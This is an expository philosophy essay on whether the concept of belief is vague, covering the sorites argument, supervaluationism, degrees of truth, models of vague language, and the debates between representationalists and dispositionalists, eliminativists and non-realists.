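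The premise "if she believes it at step 500, she believes it at step 501" fails on only one precisification, the one that makes 500 the last step at which she believes it. The premise is therefore not quite true, but it isn't false either. Each precisification makes exactly one "if" premise fail, and it is a different premise each time. So it is true that some premise fails, but not true of any particular premise that it fails. This explains why the argument breaks down and why nobody can find the faulty step.

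The argument about Geraldine still holds as well. On every precisification, either she believes that Adam smokes or she doesn't, and either way she is insincere with someone. But it is not true that she is insincere with her friend, nor is it true that she is insincere with Adam. Supervaluationists have to accept that "she is insincere with one of them" can be true when neither particular claim is.

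Many philosophers find that hard to accept. Rosanna Keefe defends it by arguing that supervaluationism does better overall than its rivals. Supervaluationism faces a further problem if we add the word "definitely" to the language, as we must to talk about borderline cases. Williamson points out that several standard forms of inference then become unreliable, including the argument by cases that Frege's logic was meant to protect.

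Real precisifications of "believes" would also be much harder to list than these 401, because each would have to settle every way the concept is vague.

### Degrees of truth

Another response is that truth comes in degrees, from 0 for wholly false to 1 for wholly true. "Nora believes it" might be true to degree 1 at step 0, 0.999 at step 1, 0.5 at step 500 and 0 at step 1,000. A degree of truth measures how close the sentence about Nora is to being true, whereas her credence would measure how confident she is of the number.

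On a standard rule, which comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" sentence loses as much truth as there is a drop from its first part to its second. Each step of the sorites involves a drop of 0.001, so each "if" premise is true to degree 0.999. That is close enough to 1 for people to accept it without hesitation. But the losses add up:

degree of truth after n steps = 1 − 0.001 × n

After 1,000 steps nothing is left. Some logicians call the argument valid but say its premises are not perfectly true. Kenton Machina calls it invalid, because the conclusion is less true than the least true premise.

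This is probably the most natural diagnosis of what goes wrong when Nora forgets, but it has odd results in the middle of the series. Under the usual rules, "either she believes it or she doesn't" is only half true at step 500, and so is "she believes it and she doesn't". A supervaluationist can say that the first is true and the second false, which sounds better. Dorothy Edgington's theory of degrees avoids the problem, but she has to give up the idea that the degree of an "or" sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts.

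It is also unclear where the numbers come from. Nothing about Nora makes 0.5 right for step 500 and 0.48 wrong. One man might be able to recite his old number after a prompt but not recognize it on a list, while another recognizes it but can't recite it. We may be unable to say whether "he believes it" is truer of the first man or the second. The encyclopedia makes the same point about "red", because patches of color can differ in hue, brightness and saturation. Belief involves many more dimensions, so a single scale from 0 to 1 fits it worse.

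### Borderline cases of "borderline"

We can repeat the sorites with "clearly believes" in place of "believes". Nora clearly believes the number at step 0, and it is hard to accept that a single unnoticeable step could end the clear cases. Yet the supervaluationist's precisifications began at exactly step 300, and someone can ask why 299 was not acceptable. Someone who thinks truth comes in degrees has to say when "Nora believes it" stops being wholly true. On the simple formula this happens at step 1, which is surely too early, and any later choice introduces another sharp line. The problem is worst for anyone who holds a theory with three values (true, false and indeterminate), because they have to explain two boundaries, like those twilight has with day and night.

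Epistemicists have less trouble here because they hold that "borderline", like any other vague word, has sharp but unknowable edges, so the second sorites has the same solution as the first. Michael Tye, who uses three truth values, tries to avoid drawing new sharp boundaries by stating his theory in vague terms. That may be the best a critic of sharp boundaries can do, but a theory that depends on vagueness is a less satisfying explanation of it.

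### Concepts that work without boundaries

Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned Frege's demand. In sections 68 to 88 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he recalls Frege's comparison between a concept and an area, and asks whether it is senseless to say "Stand roughly there" while pointing to a spot. The other person would know what to do. Similarly, people use the word "game" without drawing a boundary around games. They can draw one for a special purpose, but the word is usable without one, just as people could measure in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimeters.

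Wittgenstein also denied that there is one ideal of exactness. A customer who doesn't give a carpenter the width of a table to a thousandth of an inch has still been exact enough. Someone who uses sharp outlines to copy a picture whose colors run into one another will find that many outlines fit equally well and none is right. A supervaluationist could accept this as a description of precisifications, but Wittgenstein's point was that the blurred picture may be exactly what we need.

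Friedrich Waismann gave another reason to think that Frege asked too much. In a 1945 paper on verifiability, he said that most empirical concepts have what he called open texture. Someone might understand "cat" perfectly well and still not know what to say if a creature that looked and behaved like a cat grew to a gigantic size. Waismann thought that more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can list everything that might happen. We could stipulate that Nora believes the number as long as she can produce it within ten seconds, which deals with the 1,000 steps. But we may not have thought about what to say if her fingers still dial the number correctly when she can neither recite nor recognize it.

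Mark Sainsbury argues that vague concepts have no boundaries of any sort, not even around their borderline cases. He compares them to magnetic poles, which attract some objects strongly and others weakly, rather than to pigeonholes, which an object is either in or out of. This view fits Schwitzgebel's stereotypes well, and it removes the reason to look for the step at which the borderline cases begin.

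Wittgenstein and Waismann describe how people manage with vague concepts, but they don't tell us which premise of the sorites is false. Diana Raffman offers an answer that stays close to what speakers do. If someone asks an observer about Nora at each step in turn, the observer has to stop saying "she believes it" somewhere, and several stopping places are equally permissible. Relative to any one of them, a premise of the sorites is false. But the choice among them is arbitrary, so another observer who stops 40 steps later makes no mistake. Raffman's theory keeps classical logic and doesn't require a hidden fact about which observer is right.

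The sorites is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants a logic of vague concepts, and every solution has a drawback. It is a much weaker argument for changing the concept of belief. People who use "believes" stop applying it to Nora before step 1,000. The solutions agree that people succeed in this, but differ over how to describe it.

### Why exact words should do better

An argument from economics, rather than logic, bears more directly on whether people would do better with a sharpened concept. Barton Lipman's *Why is Language Vague?* (2025; first version 1999) shows that in standard models of communication, speakers who want the same thing never gain by being vague. In the abstract, Lipman answers the title question with only the sentence "I don't know."

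In one of his examples, a speaker describes a stranger whom the hearer has to meet at the airport. In the simplest case, only two people are waiting. Their heights are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (the shortest possible height) to 1 (the tallest). The speaker knows the stranger's height but not the other person's, and can say only "tall" or "short". The hearer can see which of the two is taller. She approaches the taller one if she hears "tall" and the shorter one if she hears "short".

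If the stranger's height is h, the chance that the other person is shorter is also h. So "tall" leads the hearer to the right person with probability h, and "short" with probability 1 − h. An exact speaker says "tall" whenever h is above 0.5, so she always chooses the word with the better chance. Her success rate, averaged over all heights, is 3/4. A vague speaker says "tall" with probability h. Her success rate for a given height is h² + (1 − h)², which averages to 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. Without any description, the hearer would be right half the time.

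The reason is that the vague speaker behaves as if she picked a new cut-off at random every time she spoke. A fixed cut-off at c succeeds at a rate of 1/2 + c − c², which is 0.75 for a cut-off of 0.5, 0.74 for 0.6 and only 0.5 for 0 or 1. The vague speaker's 2/3 is the average of the rates for all cut-offs from 0 to 1, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Lipman's proof generalizes this to any number of words and any purpose the speaker and hearer share. If a language involving chance achieves the best possible result, some exact language does just as well.

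The theorem allows the loss from vagueness to be small. The vague speaker in the example has no clear cases except at the very ends of the scale, which makes her word far vaguer than the real "tall". A more realistic speaker might always say "short" below 0.4 and "tall" above 0.6, and shift evenly from one word to the other in between. She would succeed about 74.7% of the time, against 75% for the exact speaker. The loss is tiny when the borderline region is narrow, because she wavers only where neither word is much better than the other.

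Lipman considers several obvious objections. If the speaker can't see the stranger's height exactly, she can still apply an exact rule to her impression of it. If "tall" must mean different things for babies and basketball players, each group can have its own cut-off, such as 15 inches for a newborn and 6 feet 10 inches for a player. Similarly, people may have different purposes in asking what Juliet, the professor with divided attitudes to race, believes, and each purpose can have its own cut-off as long as both parties know which one applies. The many dimensions of belief are not a problem either. The best language for describing people by height and weight might have a word like "large", with no exact limit for either quantity alone but an exact rule for combining them.

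Lim and Wu, in *Vague language and context dependence*, propose counting such context dependence as a form of vagueness. They find that the best languages for many ordinary conversations have it, and that people in laboratory experiments can use it to convey information. This is good evidence that context-dependent words are useful, but Lipman could accept this, because such words need not be vague in his sense.

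Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, compare Lipman's result with an account on which vague words can be strictly more informative than precise ones. In their account, a speaker who is unsure of the facts uses a vague word to convey something about what she thinks likely. Lipman answers that she could do at least as well with words that stood for exact sets of such opinions. He notes that they implicitly assume that reporting one's probabilities directly would be harder or take more effort.

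Lipman does not recommend that anyone speak more exactly. He thinks an exact language would be harder to converse in, and that if a model implies the whole world has used an inferior language for thousands of years, the model must have left something out. Correia and Franke reach a similar conclusion in *Towards an Ecology of Vagueness*. They argue that since people mostly communicate well, the fault must lie in theorists' ideas about what shapes language. The useful question is what the model omits, and whether the missing factor makes vagueness an advantage or only a drawback worth accepting for the sake of something else.

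### Does vagueness save effort?

One possible advantage of vague words is that they save effort. Kees van Deemter, a computer scientist who works on programs that turn data into text, has suggested that a vague word can spare the speaker a measurement and the hearer an unnecessary detail. A nurse who tells a visitor that a patient has a high temperature has said enough, and "39.82 degrees" would only give the visitor more to take in. The saving is real, but much of it comes from giving less detail, which the exact phrase "above 38 degrees" also does.

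Van Deemter has also argued that vague words help people search. In an early version of the argument, "tall" divides people into tall, short and average, so a hearer looking for a tall man has to check a third of them instead of half. Franke, Jäger and van Rooij, in *Vagueness, Signaling & Bounded Rationality*, object that this advantage comes from having three categories, whether or not their boundaries are vague. At most, the argument supports drawing finer and finer distinctions.

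*Vagueness facilitates search*, by van Deemter, gives a better version, in which speakers draw the line in different places. Suppose a witness tells a guard that the culprit, one of ten people, is tall. The witness counts the five tallest as tall, but the guard counts only the three tallest. If the guard trusts his own line, he checks his three first and then the other seven in any order, which takes four checks on average. If he treats "tall" as a matter of degree and works down from the tallest, he needs only three on average. He therefore does better not to rely on a line that the witness may not share. But he gains by using the order of heights, which he could do even with an exact definition of "tall". Van Deemter himself allows that theories with only two truth values can explain the benefit, provided they include degrees.

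In *Vagueness as Cost Reduction*, Matt Green and van Deemter also tested whether readers find vague words easier, by showing people squares containing dots and asking them to choose a square. In a pilot experiment with fewer than ten dots per square, exact instructions such as "choose the square with two dots" worked better if one square had four dots or fewer, because people recognize such small numbers at a glance. With more dots, "many" was quicker than a number, but only when the instruction referred to the fuller square.

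In the second experiment, which used larger numbers, the 20 participants took 930 milliseconds on average to follow instructions with "few" or "many", and 1,246 milliseconds to follow instructions with an exact number. They also made about half as many errors with the vague instructions. But vagueness may not explain these results, because the vague instructions also contained no numbers. And with only two squares to choose from, "the square with many dots" was not vague in practice.

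The third experiment separated these factors. There were now three squares, so that one of them could be a borderline case, and the instructions came in four forms:

| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| With a number | "the square with 16 dots" | "a square with about 20 dots" |
| Without a number | "the square with the fewest dots" | "a square with few dots" |

The 30 participants responded in 1,911 milliseconds on average when the instructions had no number and in 3,773 when they had one. Vagueness made no reliable difference to response time in either case, but people picked the borderline square in 21.9% of trials with vague instructions and in 11.3% of trials with exact ones. Picking that square is a drawback if the speaker has a particular square in mind, but it isn't an error if any square with few dots will do.

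Instructions without numbers also let people compare the squares with one another instead of estimating how many dots each contained. In Green and van Deemter's *The utility of vagueness*, all the instructions included a number, and 38 volunteers had either to match it or to make a comparison. Comparing was faster, and vagueness again had no general benefit. People did respond slightly faster to "far fewer than 20 dots" than to "fewer than 20 dots". But if the squares had 6, 15 and 24 dots, the vaguer phrase arguably fit only one square, while the exact phrase fit two. A 2019 chapter, *The Elusive Benefits of Vagueness*, reports further experiments and, as its title suggests, the benefits have been hard to find.

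These experiments are good evidence that readers benefit from avoiding numbers and from being able to compare, and that exact words such as "fewest" can provide both advantages. But they did not measure speakers' effort, and they used dots, which anyone with enough time can count. Belief has no short exact phrase comparable to "the fewest", so an exact report of what Geraldine believes might have to describe a long list of dispositions. A vague word would then save effort, but nobody has compared it with a short exact substitute, and the saving might again come from saying less.

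### Learning from a few cases

People rarely hear a definition when they learn a word. Sainsbury says they work outwards from central cases rather than inwards from a boundary. Lipman doubts that this explains why "tall" is vague, because a learner could look up the limit in a dictionary and use a tape measure. He finds the idea more attractive for words such as "nice", where there is nothing simple to measure. Belief is more like niceness than height in this respect, so his objection is weak here.

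*The Evolution of Vagueness* (O'Connor, 2013) simulates players who learn to communicate from scratch. The sender sees which of many similar states the world is in and sends a signal, and the receiver then chooses an act. Both earn more the better the act suits the state. The sender can be pictured as having an urn of colored balls for each state and drawing a ball to choose a signal. After a success, she adds balls of the same color to the urn, which makes her more likely to repeat the choice.

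Cailin O'Connor compares learners who change only the urn they just used with learners who also change the urns for similar states. In one example, a success in state 5 adds 4.61 balls to that state's urn, 2.79 to the urns for states 4 and 6, and 0.62 to those for states 3 and 7. This second kind of learning resembles how people and animals generalize from one stimulus to others like it. It also guarantees blurred boundaries, because every success near the edge of a signal's range also adds balls for that signal to urns just past the edge.

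Learners who generalize do much better when there is a lot to learn and little time. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, they achieved 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, while learners who did not generalize achieved 41%. If the game is smaller or lasts longer, those who generalize less catch up and overtake them, since their signals become more exact. O'Connor accepts Lipman's result and treats vagueness as a side effect of a good way of learning. She acknowledges that a cleverer learner might be both quick and exact. Her model therefore shows why vagueness may be tolerable, but gives no reason to want blurred boundaries for their own sake.

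Franke and colleagues get a similar result by modeling other human limitations. In one of their simulations, players remember only the last 200 rounds of a game with 500 states and three signals. Each signal has a sharp boundary at any moment, but the boundary shifts as old rounds drop out of memory, so it looks blurred over time. A language could therefore be vague even if each speaker followed an exact rule at every moment.

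In their other model the players make mistakes, and choose an option with a probability that depends on how useful it is:

P(option i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the usefulness of option i, and λ measures how reliably a player picks the better option. At λ = 0 the players choose at random. In a game with 100 states and three signals, they begin to communicate when λ is above about 4, and their signals then have blurred boundaries. As λ increases further, the players come closer to perfect rationality and make fewer mistakes. In this model, too, vagueness results from human limitations and does not help people overcome them.

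These results explain why an ordinary person's concept of belief would be vague even if nobody benefited from the vagueness. They do not settle whether specialists, who have more time and can write down their rules, would do better with a sharper concept.

### Rules for cases that nobody foresees

Lipman's proof assumes that the speaker and the hearer can allow for every possible situation in advance, which lawmakers can rarely do. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Waismann, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it excludes an electric toy car, which its makers may never have thought about.

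Hart says that lawmakers do not know what situations will arise, so they have not fully decided what they want. They wanted a quiet park but did not consider whether to sacrifice some quiet for the pleasure of children with toy cars. A definition of "vehicle" that covered every case would settle this question before anyone had thought about it. Hart concludes that we should not want such a rule even as an ideal.

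Timothy Endicott, another philosopher of law, argues that exact rules can also be arbitrary in ways that defeat their purpose. An exact law against child neglect, for example, might forbid parents to leave a child under 12 alone for more than 30 minutes. It would condemn a parent who left a sensible 11-year-old reading at home for 35 minutes, and excuse one who left a toddler beside a pond for 20 minutes. A vaguer law against exposing children to unnecessary risk would probably get both cases right. Endicott does not claim that vague laws are always better. For a voting age, it matters more that everyone can tell who qualifies than that the line reflects each person's maturity.

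Contracts that require a party to take "appropriate care" or to act "with all due speed" work in a similar way. The parties hope the meaning will be clear enough when something unexpected happens. Lipman mentions this as a promising reason for vagueness, but he says no plausible model yet captures what the parties are doing.

Roy Sorensen objects that the law benefits from general words and from delegation, not from the borderline cases that come with them. It can be sensible to leave a question to a judge who will know more than the lawmakers did. But in an absolute borderline case, the judge has to decide without a right answer to find, so Sorensen considers borderline cases only a nuisance.

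Sorensen is right that nobody gains from the toy car being a borderline case, but it is harder to see how lawmakers could keep the benefits of a vague word without such cases. They could write an exact rule and let a park keeper make exceptions, but they would have to tell the keeper what to consider, and "reasonable exceptions" is as vague as "vehicle". Of the replies to Lipman, this one comes closest to showing that a vague word can be better than any exact replacement available at the time, even if its borderline cases remain a drawback.

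Like lawmakers, people who talk about beliefs often can't foresee how their words will be applied. Someone who says Geraldine doesn't believe her son smokes can't know every use a listener will make of the remark, or every situation Geraldine will face. An exact definition of belief would have to fix how much each of her dispositions counts before anyone knew which would matter. Leaving this open helps only if the people who later apply the word can judge new cases well, just as the law depends on sensible judges.

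## The case from cognitive science: belief as a stored state, or a concept to replace

In the sorites argument, Nora forgets her old telephone number in 1,000 tiny steps, and nobody can find the last step at which she believes it. Representationalists regard a belief as a stored representation, so they think there is more to look for, since Nora's memory may still hold the number after she can no longer say it. The vagueness would then lie mainly in how people talk about her. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel calls representationalism probably the dominant model of belief in recent philosophy, although he rejects it. Other critics also trace the vagueness to ordinary talk, but they conclude that science should drop the concept of belief or give it a smaller role.

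### What stored representations explain

People told to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the "non-diamonds and non-hearts", although both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use this 1950s result in *Against dispositionalism* and explain it by the form of the sorters' beliefs about the task. On their account, someone given the negative instruction has a representation that contains two negations, so when she sees a spade she has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before she can act. A dispositionalist can say that one group is disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this does not explain the difference.

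They find similar evidence in experiments on reasoning. In one, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then a 3 appeared too briefly for them to notice it. This made an 8 easier for them to process, but an equally brief 8 did not make a 3 easier to process. Only the inference from 3 to 8 is valid, so the result suggests that the mind draws some inferences automatically, from the form of its representations.

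Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that information that conflicts with a belief causes discomfort, and that people relieve this discomfort in whatever way is easiest. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), people turned knobs for no purpose and were then asked to tell others that the task was fun. Those who received $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so people who received $1 could avoid thinking badly of themselves by deciding that the task really had been fun.

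Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum apply the theory to Geraldine, who criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs. The conversation activates both her belief that her son smokes marijuana and her belief that he doesn't, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Schwitzgebel included the criticism because it sounds natural, but his account does not explain it.

The evidence from dissonance is weaker than it looked in 2018. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested a standard version of the effect in 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants. The theory predicts that people who freely agree to write an essay against their own opinion will change their minds more than people who have little choice, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Writing such an essay did shift people's attitudes, compared with writing a neutral one, but the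 law of belief that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe may not be the reason.

Another of their examples is the "sleeper effect", in which a claim that someone rejected because of its source becomes more convincing over time. They doubt that a disposition could grow stronger without ever being triggered. But a rubber band can become more brittle in a drawer without anyone stretching it. Something in the rubber must explain that change, and a dispositionalist can say that something in the mind likewise explains the sleeper effect.

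Dispositionalists can give this reply to most of the findings. Salt and sugar are both soluble, although salt dissolves because water pulls its ions apart and sugar dissolves as whole molecules. Similarly, stored representations might explain why people have the dispositions that go with a belief without being the belief itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject this compromise. They argue that dispositions alone do not cause actions, and that if representations explain how beliefs lead to actions and further beliefs, a theory of belief must include representations.

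They say much the same about personality traits. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps us predict that she won't have credit card debt, but in their view her conscientiousness is not one of the inner causes of her behavior. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be interesting to discover a brain structure behind extraversion, but he would not say that extraversion is that structure. The experiments cannot settle this, because both sides can expect the same results from people whose dispositions come from stored representations. The two sides disagree about what to say when someone has the dispositions without the representations, or the reverse.

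### In-between cases as conflict or failed retrieval

David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Representationalists can explain this by supposing that memory has separate stores, so inconsistent beliefs survive because the mind seldom retrieves them together. On this view, Geraldine has two contradictory beliefs about her son. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is absorbed in a client's account, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can answer that she believes both.

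Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's account lumps together cases that differ in important ways. They explain four of his examples as follows:

| Example | Mixed dispositions | Representationalist explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An old friend's name | Someone cannot recall the name "Konstantin" but can pick it from a list. | The name is still in memory, but attempts to retrieve it often fail. |
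| Antonio | In church he feels sure that there is a higher power. In debates he does not defend religion. | He has conflicting beliefs, and his surroundings affect which one guides him. |
| Ben | He tells his wife that a bridge has closed, but drives toward it the next morning. | His new belief fails to override a habit or an older belief. |
| Juliet, in a version about beauty | She says sincerely that all races are equally beautiful, but responds more favorably to conventional white beauty. | Her conscious belief conflicts with information that only automatic processes use. |

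These explanations suggest different remedies. A hint may help with Konstantin's name, and a note on the dashboard would probably help Ben, but neither would help Antonio much. We could not learn this from a bare list of dispositions. Schwitzgebel can use these explanations, but he denies that we need them to say what the person believes.

Representationalists sometimes disagree about what the mind has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that someone like Juliet has both a racist belief and an egalitarian one. Moore and Botterill think she has one belief and another kind of state that works unconsciously. They acknowledge that it is unclear where beliefs end and such states begin. For example, a passenger on a fast train sees many things without taking much notice, and it is hard to say whether each glimpse produces a short-lived belief.

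They do not claim that looking inside the mind would remove all the vagueness either. A representation may influence nearly everything a person does or only one automatic process, and may do so daily or once in a lifetime. Moore and Botterill say that representationalism needs no rule for how much influence counts as "really" believing something. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum likewise expect ordinary yes-or-no answers to fail in many cases. Their theory is supposed to give definite answers about what the mind has stored, but the everyday question of what Juliet believes remains about as vague as it was.

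Whether a belief is stored may also be vague. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, lists gradual change among three problems for representationalism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a stored belief can be more or less accessible. It may be available to more or fewer mental processes, under more or fewer conditions, and with more or less effort. Nora might therefore still have the number in memory at step 600, when she can only recognize it. Reduced access accounts for much of her decline, but the number may eventually leave her memory too. If memory traces weaken gradually, we can repeat the sorites argument with "stored" in place of "believes".

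### Whether beliefs have stereotypes at all

Moore and Botterill conclude that a belief does not dispose anyone to do anything by itself, because its effects depend on the person's desires, other beliefs and situation. Socrates drank his hemlock believing there was enough to kill him, while most people with that belief would put the cup down. Moore and Botterill think this makes beliefs quite unlike greed or a short temper, which people show in definite ways. In their view, a belief is information, which people can put to any use.

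They accept that some beliefs have something like a stereotype. People who believe it is raining usually take an umbrella, because nearly everyone wants to stay dry. But someone who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, and a full list of reactions would also have to cover people at airports and on battlefields. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena has almost no typical effects apart from saying so when asked, and even that depends on wanting to be informative. The effects can also change while the belief stays the same. Someone may know for years that the rocks on her land contain lithium, but act on it only once battery makers need the metal.

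Schwitzgebel deals with such variation by including it in the stereotype. A person who finds plaid dungarees hideous would normally refuse to wear them but might put on a pair to drive away a suitor, and Schwitzgebel counts that disposition as part of the belief too. Moore and Botterill compare this kind of account to defining the distance between two places by the time it takes to travel between them by every possible means of transport. Readers can work out the suitor example because they know what the person believes and wants. This suggests that the content of a belief comes first and the dispositions follow from it. Schwitzgebel could answer that understanding the content is the ability to work out such cases, but he would then need to explain how people do so without already grasping the content.

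This argument bears more on the comparison between beliefs and traits than on vagueness. If a belief's effects vary so much with everything else in a person's mind, we will often learn less about her behavior from knowing that she has a particular belief than from knowing that she is hot-tempered.

### Counting beliefs, and minds unlike ours

Schwitzgebel believes that there are eight planets, and he thinks he also believes there are fewer than nine. He then asks whether he believes there are fewer than ten, or fewer than 127. On a dispositional account, little depends on the answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could answer such questions. Retrieving a stored belief should usually take less time than inferring a new one, so a person who has stored only "there are eight planets" should confirm this faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". They add that response times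 are not always a safe guide, since someone may take longer to remember an old password than to judge whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush, even if she has never considered that question.

Schwitzgebel calls the question of how many beliefs a person has stored a pseudo-puzzle, which arises only because a theory assumes that beliefs are separate items. Suppose Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer from the fridge. If there are ten ways to describe the drink, ten to describe where it is and ten to describe how it got there, she could have 1,000 slightly different beliefs about it. A representationalist has to say how many of these her mind has stored and which of them made her stand up.

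A question can sound odd and still be a real one, and reaction times are some evidence about what people have stored. But a slow response may come from an inference or from a memory that is hard to retrieve, so reaction times alone would not tell us how many beliefs Cynthia has. For everyday purposes, it is enough to know that she thinks there is beer in the fridge.

In the blog post *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel says that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive scientists found the structure that people have when they believe, for instance, that their daughter is at school. Until then, he considers it premature to commit to any particular architecture. His 2026 argument would still apply after such a discovery. He now argues that a theory of the human cognitive system would be a theory of one kind of mind, and that an account of belief in general should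 also cover aliens and conscious machines, if there are any.

Schwitzgebel illustrates this with two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have the same dispositions but very different inner workings. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we could say that Jordan has "schmeliefs". But we would also want a word for what they have in common. He expects we would use this word most of the time, especially for new acquaintances, whose inner workings we do not know.

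This is a good argument about everyday speech, but it is less clear that psychologists should follow it. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes and live in similar ways, but biologists still need words that separate them. Someone who studies human memory may likewise need a narrow concept that applies to Trina and not to Jordan. Representationalists also need not model all belief on that of adult humans who use language. Moore and Botterill think that some beliefs resemble maps, images or tastes more than sentences, and that this helps explain how animals and infants can have beliefs.

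### Replacing the concept of belief

In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland treats everyday talk about beliefs and desires as a theory, which philosophers call folk psychology, and argues that it is a poor one. He says it explains little about sleep, mental illness, memory or how people catch a ball, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and does not fit well with the rest of science. He thought neuroscience might do away with beliefs as chemistry did away with phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Vagueness plays only a small part in his argument, since a theory with sharp concepts could fail in all these ways.

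Stephen Stich, in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), counts vagueness and dependence on context against the concept of belief. He thinks "she believes that p" means roughly that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "p" sincerely. States can be similar in several respects, such as how they interact with other states, what they refer to and which other beliefs the person holds. Context determines which respects matter and how much similarity is enough.

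Stich describes Mrs. T, an elderly woman who was losing her memory. She could still say that someone had assassinated President McKinley, but she could no longer say what an assassination was or whether McKinley was dead. It seems wrong to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, although there was no exact moment when she stopped believing it. Mrs. T had lost most of the other beliefs that made sense of her sentence, whereas Nora loses a single number.

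Schwitzgebel could describe Mrs. T as in between believing and not believing. Stich objects that such a concept is unsuitable for scientific laws. A law about "people who believe that p" would apply only to people similar enough to the scientist who states it. There would be no definite answer about whether it applied to young children, people with brain damage or people with very unfamiliar ideas, even if the same mental processes were at work in all of them. He proposes that cognitive science instead classify mental states by their form and causal relations, ignoring what they are about.

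This objection to vagueness is stronger than Frege's because it identifies something science might lose. But it depends on there being better laws stated in terms of form, and it gives parents and detectives no reason to stop talking about beliefs. In *Unreal Beliefs*, an introduction to a 2026 collection of papers, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report that hardly anyone now defends replacing the concept altogether. They say this is mainly because everyday life and the sciences of the mind both seem to need it.

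### Beliefs that exist but do not form a natural kind

The collection discusses a 2024 book by Krzysztof Posłajko, also called *Unreal Beliefs*, which takes a milder position. He accepts that people have beliefs but denies that belief is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in nature. *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his reply to the critics, explains the difference with examples. The many types of valve have nothing interesting in common beyond what follows from the definition of a valve, but predators seem to share many features besides hunting other animals, so a biologist who learns that an animal is a predator can predict other things about it. Posłajko thinks that belief is more like "valve". He also compares it to "head of state", a category that is useful for diplomatic protocol but supports few, if any, surprising generalizations.

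Part of Posłajko's evidence comes from psychology. He says that cognitive psychologists have not agreed on criteria for detecting beliefs, and suggests that they use the word "belief" for several distinct mechanisms and processes. The passage is from his book, and Zawidzki quotes it in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*.

He also claims that "belief" has many possible precisifications and that none seems objectively best. Supervaluationists could say this of any vague word, and they would look for what is true on every precisification. Posłajko instead asks whether any precisification would support surprising generalizations while keeping the ideas that beliefs have content and cause behavior. If psychologists found one, he says, the realists would be winning, and the many other precisifications would not matter. He sees no good evidence of one so far, so he tentatively concludes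 that belief is not a natural kind.

Zawidzki objects that people would hardly talk about beliefs so much if it did not help them predict behavior. A detective, for example, may trick a suspect into incriminating himself by keeping track of what the suspect does not know. Posłajko replies that people may make many of their predictions without ascribing beliefs, and use the word "believes" mainly to report the results. He also thinks a belief by itself supports few predictions. In an example he takes from Crispin Wright, someone who believes the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may go in because she likes cold water.

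Moore and Botterill, who think that beliefs are stored information, make almost the same point about Socrates. But besides the belief, the detective knows that the suspect wants to avoid prison, and he can infer a good deal from the two facts together. The example shows that belief is useful for prediction, although it may not yield the surprising generalizations about believers that Posłajko asks for.

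The findings Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list are better candidates, because few people would expect a smaller payment to make a dull task seem more enjoyable. If such results held for beliefs of every kind, they would be strong evidence against Posłajko. He could answer that they concern several mechanisms, or that the best-known effect did poorly in a large 2024 replication. His doubts are reasonable for now, but the next decade of experiments could change that.

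He is content for people to keep ascribing beliefs, but he would like them to do so only to make sense of actions and to ask what reasons could justify them. He thinks people mistakenly assume that a belief is an inner cause. Schwitzgebel doubts that they make this mistake. He points out that "the glass broke because it was fragile" mentions a disposition, so saying that someone acted "because" of a belief does not commit the speaker to a hidden inner state.

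In the same reply, Posłajko answers Schwitzgebel's suggestion that anyone who thinks belief has no hidden essence should be willing to ascribe beliefs to robots. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and steers itself toward goals set by its makers, but has no motivations or plans of its own. He is inclined to say that it does not believe anything, because its network of dispositions is too limited. He adds that we should ask whether we want to call robots believers, given our social and moral aims.

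Both philosophers decide the matter by dispositions, so neither can appeal to the robot's inner workings to show that the other's standard is wrong. They have made the same vague concept more exact in different ways. If no way of making it more exact is objectively best, as Posłajko says, they can only argue about which is more useful.

### Explication

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called this kind of improvement "explication". To explicate a concept is to replace it with a more exact one that can do its work, usually in science. Carnap gave four requirements:

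- The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, although the match need not be close.
- It should have exact rules of use.
- It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it helps scientists to state many general laws.
- It should be as simple as the other requirements allow.

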